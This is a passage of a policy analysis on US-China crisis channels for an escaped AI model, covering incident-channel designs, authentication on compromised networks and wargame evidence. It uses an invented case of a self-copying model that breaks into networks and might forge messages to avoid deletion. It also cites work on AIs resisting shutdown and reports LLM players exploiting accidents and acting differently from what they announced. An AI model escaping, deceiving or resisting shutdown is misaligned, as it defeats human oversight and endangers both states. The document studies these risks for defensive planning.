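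Freeman and McFarland collect several explanations for Beijing's reluctance to use crisis channels. Chinese officials may regard the channels as "seatbelts for speeders" because they make it safer for the United States to operate close to China. Some Chinese strategists see a crisis as a chance to show resolve and gain leverage, and a quick reassurance would lose that chance. China's system also concentrates authority at the top. An official who spoke to foreigners without instructions could be accused of being under foreign influence, so officials wait until the leaders agree on a response, which may take days.

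Other explanations concern the wider US-China relationship. Hu Bo of Peking University argues that China, as the weaker military power, cannot be as open as the United States. Wu Riqiang of Tsinghua University says Beijing puts secrecy and its ability to retaliate ahead of reassurance. Freeman and McFarland add that Beijing sees Washington's refusal to respect China's political system and core interests as the real source of instability, a problem that a hotline cannot fix.

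An analyst should distinguish slow decisions from deliberate silence, because they call for different remedies. The 2001 delay fits slow decision-making, since an answer came after 12 hours. In 2023, China's defense ministry said that the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere" for talks, which fits deliberate silence. A text line that let a junior official acknowledge a message would help with slow decisions, but not with a government that wanted its silence to hurt.

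The one success, in 2020, was unusual because Beijing already feared an attack and wanted to know American intentions. The Pentagon had learned of that fear through unofficial contacts, similar to the back channel to China that players in RAND's exercises wanted. B would also be afraid at hour 36, which is some reason to expect it to listen, but it would be angry as well, as China was in 1999. These cases come mainly from American accounts, and six well-known crises are too few to give a reliable probability of an answer. The analyst should therefore run the model once with a prompt reply, once with a 12-hour delay and once with silence until the cabinet has decided.

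### The agreement of September 2026

On September 20, 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the talks left out chip export controls and that Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted. According to Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026), the main risks the planned talks were to cover included agents out of human control, so American officials seem to have had events like a model's escape in mind.

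President Xi Jinping visited Washington later that week, and each government published its own account of what they had agreed. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), from ChinaTechNews, quotes the White House wording. The Chinese wording is in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

| | White House | China's foreign ministry |
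|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Status of the talks | The two countries "established" them | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of them |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Agreed to establish one for "SI incidents" | Agree to establish one for "AI incidents" |

The phrase "next exchange" suggests that both governments counted the September talks as the first. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) had described them as dialogues on AI. The Chinese text adds that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible".

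The difference in names could matter. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported the White House as saying that both sides had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese text does not use it. Most researchers reserve the word for systems far more capable than people, and by that definition an escape by an ordinary AI agent would not be an "SI incident". Duty officers on the two sides should not have to settle what the term covers in the first hour of a crisis.

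It is also unclear what would trigger an alert. Huxiu's Chinese commentary *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026) described the channel as still a concept and raised the question of who would decide that an incident was a serious threat to national security. If each side decided alone, one government could flood the other with alerts or demand explanations for events that the other considered minor.

Huxiu also retells a CNN report that in the spring of 2026 an American military analyst used a chatbot to assess a Chinese cargo ship and produced a report that wrongly described it as carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. American forces were preparing to board the ship when a senior analyst rejected the report. Huxiu suggests that this incident led to the channel, but its only evidence is that the incident came first, and neither government has confirmed a link. Nobody had lost control of the chatbot,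 so a channel limited to runaway systems might not have covered this mistake, even though it could have led to an armed confrontation.

On November 10 Bessent told an audience in New York that the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the new dialogue, which was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (ChinaTechNews, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release, and said they had agreed to set up a direct channel for serious incidents. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that officials had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

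The two presidents met in Shenzhen on November 19. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for more communication on AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, but it mentions neither the dialogue nor the channel. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) says the leaders agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" and discussed superintelligence without defining it. The meeting lasted about an hour and followed new American restrictions on AI chips, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

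By early December, neither government appeared to have announced that the November dialogue had taken place or that the channel was working. Officials may have met privately, but the governments had not published which incidents would trigger an alert, which offices would send and receive it, whether those offices would be staffed at night, or whether the recipient had to reply. An analyst modeling a US-China crisis should therefore treat the channel as promised but unconfirmed, and run the model without it before testing how much it would help.

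### Three designs for an AI channel

In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Godek and Elmgren recommend a standing dialogue in which the two countries would write shared definitions of AI incidents, exchange information routinely, agree on notification procedures and review incidents afterwards. The design adapts the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which the American and Chinese militaries discuss safety at sea. Godek and Elmgren conclude from that precedent that such talks can last if the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in them.

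Elmgren and Koh, also at the institute, outline a narrower incident channel for urgent technical notices. It would be voluntary, and officials would keep it working by using it for routine exchanges. They suggest that the State Department run the American end with help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main contact with leading AI developers. China's foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's lead AI regulator. Elmgren and Koh prefer civilian agencies because political disputes often interrupt military contacts.

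In 2024, Ruhl proposed a hotline for leaders to discuss AI, either as a new line or through an explicit agreement to use existing ones. It would cover military and civilian AI systems. In one of his scenarios, an American drone malfunctions in the South China Sea and Washington needs to tell Beijing that the drone's behavior is unintended. In another, China learns that an AI system built in a third country is acquiring resources and trying to enter critical infrastructure. Ruhl also proposed an agreement to give advance notice of certain events, such as major training runs.

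| | Standing dialogue | Incident channel | Leaders' hotline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Both sides would define it together | An event that endangers life or property and needs an urgent, large-scale response | An AI accident that could escalate |
| Technical staff | Members of the subgroups | At both ends of the line | Advisers to the leaders |
| Companies | Members of the subgroups | Reached through the agencies that oversee them | No formal role |
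| Speed | Slow, but it can prepare fast procedures | Fast if both offices are always staffed | Minutes if the leaders answer, days if they don't |
| Authentication | Could agree on codes and tests in advance | Still to be designed | Still to be designed |
| A compromised network | Could plan backup routes | Needs equipment separate from office networks | A text line would be easier to protect than voice |

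The incident channel suits the running case best, but its trigger is too high. At hour 30 the company knows that a model is loose but knows of no damage. An official in A could conclude in good faith that nothing yet endangers life or property on a large scale, and send no notice. A better trigger would be any powerful model that is running outside its owner's control and may have crossed a border. This trigger would produce more false alarms, but a voluntary notice commits nobody to act, and false alarms would give staff practice.

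Elmgren and Koh would also keep attribution out of the channel and use a different forum for attacks that a state has clearly carried out. This should stop the channel from becoming a place for accusations. But at hour 36, B most wants to ask whether A's government is responsible, and if B already believes that it is, B may decide that the channel doesn't apply. A workable compromise would let each side state facts about itself, such as who owns a model and whether its own operators are inside a certain network, but ban conclusions about the other side.

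The channel cannot carry information that A's government doesn't have. Elmgren and Koh concede that incident reporting is underdeveloped in both countries, but argue that waiting for it to mature would take too long. They are probably right, because a question from abroad can speed up reporting at home. Suppose B asks at hour 40 whether any of A's AI companies has lost a model. A's duty officer need only reply that A is checking, rather than deny responsibility. With the right telephone numbers, the officer could call the few companies able to build such a model, and the company that noticed the escape at hour 30 might answer by hour 42. A's government would then learn of the escape six hours earlier than in the running case, and before the false denial at hour 44.

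A leaders' hotline is a poor channel for first contact. The leaders would know little about the model, and in the US-China case, Beijing has repeatedly declined to answer calls on this type of link. The hotline would be more useful later, if B were about to use force and only A's leader could make a promise that B would take seriously. The standing dialogue is too slow for an emergency, but it is the natural place to agree on the trigger, the telephone numbers and the codes beforehand.

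Beijing may be more willing to use a technical channel than the older lines. Elmgren and Koh note that Xi has called attention to "technological loss of control" and that China's 2025 emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. If both governments fear the same accident, neither can easily treat participation as a favor to the other. The evidence is indirect, though, because a government can plan for AI emergencies at home without being willing to call Washington.

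### Sending messages through a compromised network

In a crisis triggered by a dangerous AI system, the system might be inside the networks of the offices at both ends of a hotline, a problem older hotlines did not face. In the running case, a model that can break into company networks might also break into a ministry's. It could then read, delay or forge messages, perhaps only to avoid deletion. B would also have to consider that criminals or a third state might send a false warning in A's name.

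The 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow partly addressed the risk of forged messages. Each government encoded its messages with key tapes that it had delivered to the other through its embassy, so an outsider without the tapes could not compose a readable message. Cable and radio provided separate routes. A modern version could use dedicated devices that never connect to an office network, with keys delivered by courier. The sender could also give a short summary of each message to the other country's embassy, so that a forger would have to deceive two sets of people.

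Text has other advantages over speech. Software can now imitate an official's voice convincingly, and a written message is easier to translate, check and pass to superiors. Freeman and McFarland add, following Ruhl, that a text system could let a junior official confirm receipt without making a formal reply. Regular test messages would also help the two offices notice a blocked line, within about an hour if they exchange one every hour.

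These measures only verify who sent a message. An authentic message from A's government may still be a lie, so B should not believe it just because B trusts the equipment.

### A's first message and B's questions

In the running case, A's government should write to B within an hour of hearing from the company, before it knows the cause. By then it has already denied involvement. A suitable message, invented like the rest of the case, might read:

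> At hour 30, a company in our country found a copy of its AI model running outside its systems. It told our government at hour 48. We do not yet know whether someone stole the model or it copied itself, and we are also checking whether anyone in our own government was involved. We withdraw the denial we sent you at hour 44, before we knew any of this. Some copies may be on servers in your country. The attached file fingerprint will help you recognize them. Please isolate those servers, preserve their records and do not run the copies. We will not enter computers in your country to remove copies without your consent. Our armed forces remain at their normal level of alert. Please confirm receipt. You do not need to answer anything else yet. A technical officer is on duty at our end, and we will write again at hour 52 even if we have learned nothing new.

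The message does not call the escape an accident, because A doesn't yet know whether it was one. If A claimed an accident at hour 49 and then found a thief at hour 60, it would have to change its story again. Withdrawing the denial is embarrassing, but it prevents B from discovering the contradiction for itself, which would be worse. A also makes the admission about the company before B has traced the copies, when it can reduce B's suspicion most.

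The promise to stay out of B's computers binds A, since B is already watching its networks closely and might catch A breaking its word. In making it, A gives up the option of deleting the copies itself, even if B does nothing. A could instead promise to give 12 hours' notice before entering, but B would probably read that as a threat. The firm promise is the better choice at this stage because a secret and incomplete deletion would gain so little time.

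Sending the fingerprint also carries a risk, because B could use it to identify which files to keep if it wants the model. B's engineers could probably identify those files from the copies they have already found, so A loses little by helping them search faster.

B should confirm receipt at once and then ask questions that help it contain the copies or test A's account:

1. How does the model break into computers, and what does it look for once inside?
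2. Can anyone in A give the copies instructions or stop them?
3. Are A's own operators inside any of the infected servers?
4. Who at the company noticed the escape, and which records show the time?
5. Has A found copies on its own military or government networks?
6. Which logs has A preserved, and whom will it allow to read them?
7. What might the copies do if B cuts them off from the internet?

B already knows part of the answer to the first question, so it can compare A's reply with what its own investigation found. A mistake would not prove that A is lying, because A's officials are still learning about the model. A confident answer that contradicts B's records should worry B more than "we don't know". The third question is the most delicate because A may have been spying on B for years, as B has probably spied on A, and a full answer would expose operations unrelated to the escape. B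 could ask only about a short list of infected servers, and A could withdraw its operators from them before replying.

A must also plan for a delayed reply. If B takes 12 hours to respond, as China did in 2001, a message sent at hour 49 will be answered at hour 61, five hours before B's cabinet decides. While it waits, A should keep sending updates on the schedule it promised and deliver each one to B's embassy as well. It should not treat the silence as proof that B is preparing an attack, because B's officials may be waiting for permission to reply.

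## Testing the model with exercises and simulations

A's plan for a delayed reply assumes that B's officials would find a truthful message useful and wait for more. An analyst can test assumptions like this by having people or computer programs play the two governments.

A tabletop exercise is a discussion in which participants play officials responding to a scripted crisis. A controlled wargame puts similar groups through the same crisis with one fact changed, to see whether the change affects their choices. In a computer simulation, programs make the decisions, so the analyst can run the crisis many more times than people could play it.

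| Method | What it does best | What it cannot settle |
|---|---|---|
| Tabletop exercise | Finds options the analyst left out and information the players lack | Whether a particular fact caused the players' choices |
| Controlled wargame | Compares choices under different conditions | Whether real leaders would choose as the players did |
| Computer simulation | Explores many combinations of assumptions | Whether its rules describe governments correctly |

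None of these methods gives the probability of a real war. The timing formula for the running case, in effect a very small simulation, shows why. Suppose an analyst runs it with doubling times of 5, 10 and 20 hours and reporting delays of 0, 6, 12, 18 and 24 hours. B learns of the escape before A's government in 8 of the 15 runs, or 53 percent. The share rises to 80 percent without the 20-hour doubling time, and falls to 40 percent if the analyst adds one of 40 hours. These percentages mostly reflect which runs the analyst chose to include. The pattern across doubling times is more reliable than the percentages. B always learns first when the copies double every 5 hours and never does when they double every 20, so a reporting rule makes a difference only at doubling times in between.

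Exercises with people are also too few to measure how often something happens. If no team recommended an attack in six sessions, the true rate among such teams could be as high as 39 percent, because at that rate six sessions without that recommendation would occur about one time in 20. More sessions would narrow the range but would still measure only what players do in a game. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) points out that games give players a strong bias toward action that real officials do not have.

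### When players confront, share or cooperate

The Robot Insurgency exercises, in which players wanted to confront China or cooperate with it depending on whom they blamed, are part of a larger RAND series. Rich Girven, who works on the series, describes the goal as "not prediction but preparedness". He reports that his team ran 52 sessions of nine scenarios in about a year, with titles such as Cyber Surprise and Two Moonshots. Each session lasted two hours, and together they totaled more than 1,400 player-hours, or about 13 players per session.

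RAND ran the Two Moonshots exercise six times. It concerns a race to AGI rather than an accident. In the first turn, American intelligence agencies report that China's leaders have decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company says it has reached what it regards as AGI and asks for government support. The players advise the president after each turn.

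*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that the players' advice depended largely on what they thought the first country to reach AGI would gain. Those who expected a lasting advantage took more seriously the options that would help American AI but might destabilize relations with China. They also wanted to act faster than the government's normal procedures allow. Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity favored countering China's progress or speeding up America's. Those who put safety first were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China.

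This fits the preventive motive in the two-state game, where a government is more tempted to strike if it expects peace to end badly. But RAND did not assign these beliefs to players at random. A player who already distrusted China might have expected a decisive advantage and favored a tough response, without one causing the other. A better test would give half the teams an intelligence report that the lead will last ten years and the other half a report that it will last six months.

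The players also had to judge technical claims from a company that wanted the government's help. In the running case, A's government similarly relies on the company's technical claims, and the company may want to understate the scale of the escape.

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises built around a different crisis, held in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members. RAND Europe ran the program with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian AI research institute. In the first turn, criminals were carrying out large-scale cyberattacks with FlowGPT, a fictional model that the players' government had funded. In the second, a competitor released an equally capable model with few safety constraints and open weights, which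 anyone could download and run.

The new model made the players' task harder because the government could no longer control the danger by pressuring one developer. An escaped model creates much the same problem for A.

The officials debated whether to share information about the threat only with a small group of trusted allies or more widely, including with potential adversaries. A would face this choice when deciding whether to warn B. The exercises also showed why a government might hesitate to disclose anything. Acting against the company meant admitting that the government had backed a dangerous product, and it meant harming a national asset.

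The earlier rule for when A should warn B can account for this embarrassment. Suppose A's government had publicly backed the company, so that admitting the escape would harm it by 6 instead of 4 on the invented scale. A would warn B only if it thought the chance of discovery was above 50 percent, compared with 30 percent before. A government that plans to fund a national AI company could reduce the problem by committing in advance to report any escape.

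The officials also spent time debating whether they were in a national crisis, and afterward wanted thresholds agreed in advance. They found that international cooperation was necessary but that negotiations were too slow once the crisis had begun. These findings support preparing an incident channel early. They provide little evidence about retaliation, because the attackers were criminals and the scenario did not center on a confrontation with another state.

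### A randomized crisis game

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research organization in Washington, ran a more controlled test in 2023. Its *Algorithmic Stability* describes two tabletop exercises with 29 players, who each had at least ten years of experience in national security. They played the leaders of Green State, whose ally Orange State had a territorial dispute with Purple State. Green and Purple both had nuclear weapons.

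CSIS randomly divided the players into two groups. The only difference was that one group received intelligence on how far Purple had built AI into its armed forces and other security agencies, and the other did not. The games therefore concerned AI in a rival's forces, not a system that had escaped.

The game had three rounds:

1. A crisis began between Purple and Orange, and each player chose three responses from a list of 24 diplomatic, informational, military and economic options.
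2. Purple fired missiles at an airfield and a naval base in Orange, killing about 20 of Orange's personnel and four Green advisers. Players chose a military response and the part of Purple's military network to attack.
3. Purple launched much larger conventional strikes, hitting Green's early-warning radars and bomber bases among other targets, and threatened to use nuclear weapons.

In the first round, CSIS found no statistically significant difference in the overall intensity of the two groups' responses. Players in both groups looked for diplomatic ways out, and none relied on military options alone. But the uninformed group used moderate pressure to test Purple more often. Sixty percent of its choices were at the third of six levels of intensity, compared with 36 percent of the informed group's. In the third round, the informed group preferred limited strikes, while the uninformed group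 chose more aggressive but still non-nuclear strikes. CSIS reported that this difference was statistically significant.

CSIS interpreted the lack of differences elsewhere as evidence against the view that AI is inherently escalatory, but 29 players are too few to support that conclusion. If 30 percent of one group would choose a harsh response, a test of this size would usually miss the difference unless about 76 percent or more of the other group would do so. Players also discussed the crisis with others in their group, so their choices were not fully independent.

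The one clear difference also calls for caution because CSIS compared the groups in at least six ways. If there were no real differences, six independent tests at the usual 5 percent standard would have a 26 percent chance of producing at least one false alarm. The result is plausible, since players in the Robot Insurgency exercises also said that uncertainty would push them toward tougher responses. But the comparison needs to be repeated with more groups.

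CSIS scripted Purple's moves in advance, so Purple escalated whatever Green did. This gave both groups the same crisis and made their choices easy to compare, but the game could not show whether a restrained response would have calmed Purple. To learn whether B would respond to A's reassurance in the running case, an analyst needs people playing both sides.

In the CSIS games, some players did not want to attack the large data hubs in Purple's military network, because such hubs often share sites with energy and telecommunications equipment, and civilian deaths could deepen the conflict. When choosing from the ladder of responses, A might have the same concern about destroying data centers in B.

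### Language models as simulated leaders

Researchers have begun using language models as simulated leaders because experienced officials are hard to recruit and cannot play the same crisis hundreds of times. In an early study from 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues put several models in charge of invented countries. According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), most of the models escalated, often suddenly and without a reliable pattern, and a few runs ended in nuclear use.

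In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) staged longer contests between newer models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states in 21 games. On each turn, each player assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action from a 30-step ladder adapted from Kahn's. The action did not have to match the announcement.

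At least one player reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 95 percent of the games. Players may have fired nuclear weapons in fewer games than that, because the ladder ranks a threat of all-out nuclear attack above an actual tactical strike. If Payne counted every game that reached or passed the tactical level, some may have included only threats. It is clearer that players did not make concessions. The ladder had eight options for doing so, from a minimal concession to complete surrender, and no player ever chose one.

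Threats seldom made the opponent back down. It de-escalated after only a quarter of the 268 nuclear-level actions, which included signals and threats as well as strikes. The players' behavior also depended heavily on the scenario. GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of a deadline from the rest of the scenario, because the games with deadlines had different storylines. A player who was losing when the deadline came was also defeated for good, whereas B's cabinet would not lose a war by letting hour 66 pass.

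Payne's games also included accidents, in which the program occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one and told only that player that the change was unintended. At least one accident occurred in 86 percent of the games. Some players tried to exploit their own accidents instead of explaining them. In one game, GPT-5.2 reasoned that an accident had opened a "madman" window, because its opponent might now think it was willing to escalate unpredictably. An analyst should therefore consider a version of the running case in which A sees an advantage in leaving B afraid.

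League and Dawson got a different result with AI players. Two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, had a long-standing border dispute. When the players could set their own goals, they avoided war, though they staged nuclear demonstrations. They avoided war again after the researchers gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, this time without demonstrations. Nuclear weapons were used only in the third version, in which the researchers told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms.

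League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and do not claim to have found the cause. Their game also differed from Payne's in letting players write their own moves instead of picking from a list. But they suggest that the players' objectives drive escalation more than any built-in aggression does, and that is reason enough not to apply Payne's results directly to the running case. His players were competing for territory and could win, while neither A nor B begins the running case with anything to conquer.

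Jensen and colleagues at CSIS and Scale AI tested eight models on single decisions instead of whole games. They wrote 151 scenarios, varied the country and the wording, and asked each question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2 percent of the time. The models chose to threaten nuclear use 8 to 22 percent of the time, depending on the model.

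Part of the gap between 95 percent and less than 2 percent arises because the first figure is a share of games and the second is a share of single answers. Payne's 21 games contained 329 turns, so the two players together made about 31 decisions in an average game. If each decision had an independent 2 percent chance of nuclear use, 47 percent of games would include at least one use. For 95 percent of games to include one, the chance per decision would have to be about 9 percent. Payne's players still look more willing to use nuclear weapons, but the difference is smaller than the gap between the two original figures.

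The models' answers to the benchmark also varied between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation questions, and on 24 percent a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and in about 10 percent when advising the United States. Some of that difference may reflect real policies, but telling the AI player that B is a particular country could change how the crisis unfolds even if the other facts stay the same.

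### How far AI players resemble people

Little direct evidence shows how well these models imitate human leaders. No humans played Payne's games, and Jensen and colleagues had no expert answers to compare with their models'. Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in 2024, using a US-China crisis without nuclear options. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary, the models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their answers changed with details of the scenario. Payne adds that the models failed to adjust properly to differences between opponents. This last weakness matters most here, because the running case depends on how each government judges the other.

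People in other studies have shown more interest in settling. In the 2018 war game and survey mentioned earlier, about half the participants chose to de-escalate, and the CSIS players repeatedly looked for diplomatic ways out. Those crises were too different from Payne's for a direct comparison. Still, a real cabinet might make concessions, so an AI player that never does is a poor substitute for one.

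Running one language model a thousand times measures that model's habits precisely, much as interviewing one official a thousand times would measure that person's, but it does not solve this problem. Using several models helps, since the choice of model can change the outcome. In one of Payne's scenarios, Claude and Gemini reached the threat of all-out nuclear attack, while two copies of GPT-5.2 played 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signaling. Newer models may behave differently from these.

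AI players are more useful for checking a game before people play it. They can expose a missing option, an impossible deadline or an instruction that pushes everyone toward war. Jensen and colleagues found that models sometimes rejected the listed choices when allowed to, usually to combine options or attach conditions. The study's standard list left out private signals, consultation with allies and requests for more information. A test of the running case must include all three, since asking A a question is among the most useful things B can do at hour 36.

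### A test plan for the running case

In this plan, which is invented like the case itself, two teams of people play the two governments, and umpires play the company and the escaped copies. The teams sit in separate rooms, and each receives only the information its government would have at that hour. The analyst changes three facts and writes down the predictions before anyone plays.

| What varies | The two settings | What the escalation model predicts | What would count against it |
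|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Investigators clear A's government before B's cabinet decides, or afterward | B retaliates less often if the finding comes first | B retaliates about equally often in both settings |
| Speed | The copies double every 5 hours, or every 20 | A's first answer to B is more often false at 5 hours | A's first answer is equally accurate in both settings |
| Working channel | Technical officers can reach each other, or every call goes unanswered | Correct information arrives sooner, and fewer sessions turn hostile | Information arrives sooner, but as many sessions turn hostile |

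The main thing to measure is the highest rung either side reaches. Rungs have an order but no fixed distance between them, so an average rung would mean less than a count of the sessions that turn hostile. A session turns hostile when one government enters or attacks the other's computers, cuts its network links or uses force. Judges who do not know the settings should decide which rung each action belongs on.

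For time to first contact, the analyst should record both when the first reply arrives and when the first accurate reply arrives. In the running case, A's first reply comes 8 hours after B finds the intrusions, but it is the false denial. A's correction comes 20 hours after the discovery. The analyst should also keep any session in which the governments never make contact, because dropping those sessions would make an unreliable channel look fast.

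Three facts with two settings each make eight combinations. Playing each combination five times takes 40 sessions, and every session helps test all three facts. If the analyst expects 60 percent of sessions to turn hostile without a channel and 20 percent with one, about 20 sessions of each kind would give a good chance of detecting the difference. If the expected fall were only from 60 percent to 30, the analyst would need about 40 of each. RAND ran 52 sessions in a year, so the 40-session plan seems feasible, though games with two live teams would take longer than two hours.

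The channel may work only when the copies spread slowly. If they double every 5 hours and B's cabinet again decides 30 hours after finding the intrusions, the cabinet acts at hour 48, just as A's government learns of the escape. If they double every 20 hours, A's government learns first and can warn B. Forty sessions would be too few to measure reliably how the channel's effect changes with the speed of spread, so the analyst should treat any pattern they show as a reason to run another test.

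Players who know they are in an exercise about runaway AI will probably guess that the model acted on its own. To prevent this, the analyst should add sessions in which A's government really did send the model, and tell players beforehand that the cause varies between sessions. The analyst can also use these sessions to test whether the channel helps B judge correctly or only makes B more trusting, in which case B would retaliate less against an innocent A but also be fooled more often by a guilty one.

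The escalation model's central claim is that much of the danger comes from B's mistaken belief about the cause, so credible information that arrives in time should reduce retaliation. Suppose the analyst predicts that an early finding will cut the share of B teams that retaliate from 60 percent to 20, but 12 of 20 teams retaliate whether or not the finding comes early. The margin of error on the difference would be about 30 percentage points, so the result would rule out the predicted fall of 40 points but not a fall of 20.

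Before rejecting the claim, the analyst should check whether B's players believed the investigators, by asking them at each turn how likely they think it is that A's government is responsible. If their suspicion stayed high, the investigators did not persuade them, and the analyst can infer little from the test about what they would have done with better evidence. If they came to believe that A was innocent and retaliated just as often, the escalation model is wrong about why B strikes. The analyst would then need to look for another motive, such as punishing A for carelessness, satisfying an angry public or destroying A's lead in AI while there was an excuse.

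## Where the nuclear analogy holds and where it breaks

If B's players retaliate even when they believe A is innocent, the problem may be a part of the escalation model that was taken from nuclear strategy. The ladder, the first-strike game and the hotline all come from that field, and an AI system differs from a missile in ways that affect each of them.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. These works usually justify the comparison on the grounds that both technologies have civilian and military uses and could do catastrophic harm. They also note that, unlike nuclear weapons, AI is software, that private companies lead its development, and that governments agree less about its dangers than they did about the bomb's after Hiroshima. Hatz argues that the comparison is useful even where it fails, because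 it can show that a nuclear policy would not work for AI. An analyst can find where it fails by splitting the analogy into separate assumptions and checking each one against the running case.

| Assumption | Nuclear case | AI case | Change to the escalation model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each side fears being second | A state that waits may lose its weapons | A state that waits may lose its data centers or fall behind in AI | Record fear of attack separately from fear of falling behind |
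| An accident can look like an attack | A sensor may report missiles that do not exist | The intrusion is real, but nobody ordered it | Track what each government believes about the cause |
| Leaders can end the danger by talking | They can order their forces to stand down | They can explain the copies but not recall them | Let messages change beliefs, and let only removal reduce the number of copies |
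| Rivals share an interest in avoiding catastrophe | Both lose if war starts | Both may be victims of the AI, though perhaps not equally | Give each state its own losses from the AI |
| Only states and their forces act | Officers carry out orders | The AI has its own behavior | Add a third actor that threats against states do not deter |
| Governments own the weapons | Armed forces hold them | Companies own the models and data centers | Give companies their own information and choices |
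| Destroying a target removes the danger | A destroyed warhead is gone | Copies of the weights may survive elsewhere | Count copies and usable machines separately |
| A victim can always retaliate | Hidden forces survive a first strike | Nobody has established an equivalent | Do not assume that fear of retaliation makes waiting safe |
| Both sides recognize one clear line | Nuclear use | Damage ranges from trivial to extreme | Use several thresholds, and check them as time passes |

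### What carries over

The fear of being second carries over from the nuclear case almost unchanged, and it includes both preemptive and preventive motives. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, told a US Senate subcommittee that perceptions of AGI could become as critical as the technology itself. The analyst should therefore record what state B believes about state A's lead, even if B is wrong.

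Accidents could also look like attacks in the nuclear age. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes how a Soviet early-warning system showed incoming American missiles in 1983. The officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, correctly reported a malfunction. B's officials have a harder problem because their alarm is accurate. Someone or something is inside their networks, and rechecking the equipment will not tell them whether A's government sent it.

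Communication is valuable in both cases, but it can achieve less in an AI crisis because neither A nor B can order the copies to withdraw. In 1962 the Soviet leader could order his missiles out of Cuba once he and the American president had reached a settlement.

Rivals also share an interest in avoiding catastrophe. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, which RAND produced with the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, the former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage argues that neither the United States nor China gains if the other loses control of its AI. James Fearon points out in the same volume that Washington and Moscow came to see a common interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons.

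States that share an interest may still fail to agree. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have given an international organization a monopoly on dangerous nuclear work. One study that Hatz reviews concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. B might reject an offer from A to clean up B's servers for the same reason if A insisted that only engineers from its own company handle the copies. A joint team would take longer to assemble but would be easier for B to accept.

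### A third actor that threats do not reach

Deterrence works by changing what a government expects to suffer if it acts, but the escaped copies of the AI have no cities, trade or armed forces to lose. One of Mitre's five problems is an AI that becomes "an independent actor on the global stage". He describes one that escapes onto the internet and resists being turned off because a shutdown would interfere with its goal. A very capable system might respond to some threats or offers, but nobody knows which.

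Two of the most useful chapters on deterrence leave this possibility out. Fearon discusses the same list of problems but says he has no considered view on artificial entities. Karl Mueller mentions AI systems that start wars by themselves only in a footnote, which calls this unlikely and avoidable in the near term. Their chapters are good guides to how A and B might treat each other, but not to what the copies will do. Brundage considers a loss of control and warns that AI systems may not be deterred from escalating in the way people are.

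The third actor also weakens threats between the two states. Suppose, as an invented example, that B threatens to attack A's networks if the copies shut down a hospital in B. A's best efforts would reduce the chance of a shutdown only from 40 percent to 30 percent, because the rest depends on the copies and on B's own defenses. If the attack would do 10 units of damage to A, those efforts lower A's expected damage only from 4 to 3. Even if A does all it can, there is a 30 percent chance that B must either punish it anyway or back down. B would do better to tie the threat to something A's government controls, such as whether it hides the company's logs. A could then avoid the attack entirely by cooperating.

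An analyst can model the AI in two ways. In the simpler model, its copies multiply at a set rate and defenders delete them. In the other, the copies react, for instance by hiding when the deletions begin. Running both models shows whether a containment plan depends on the AI being passive.

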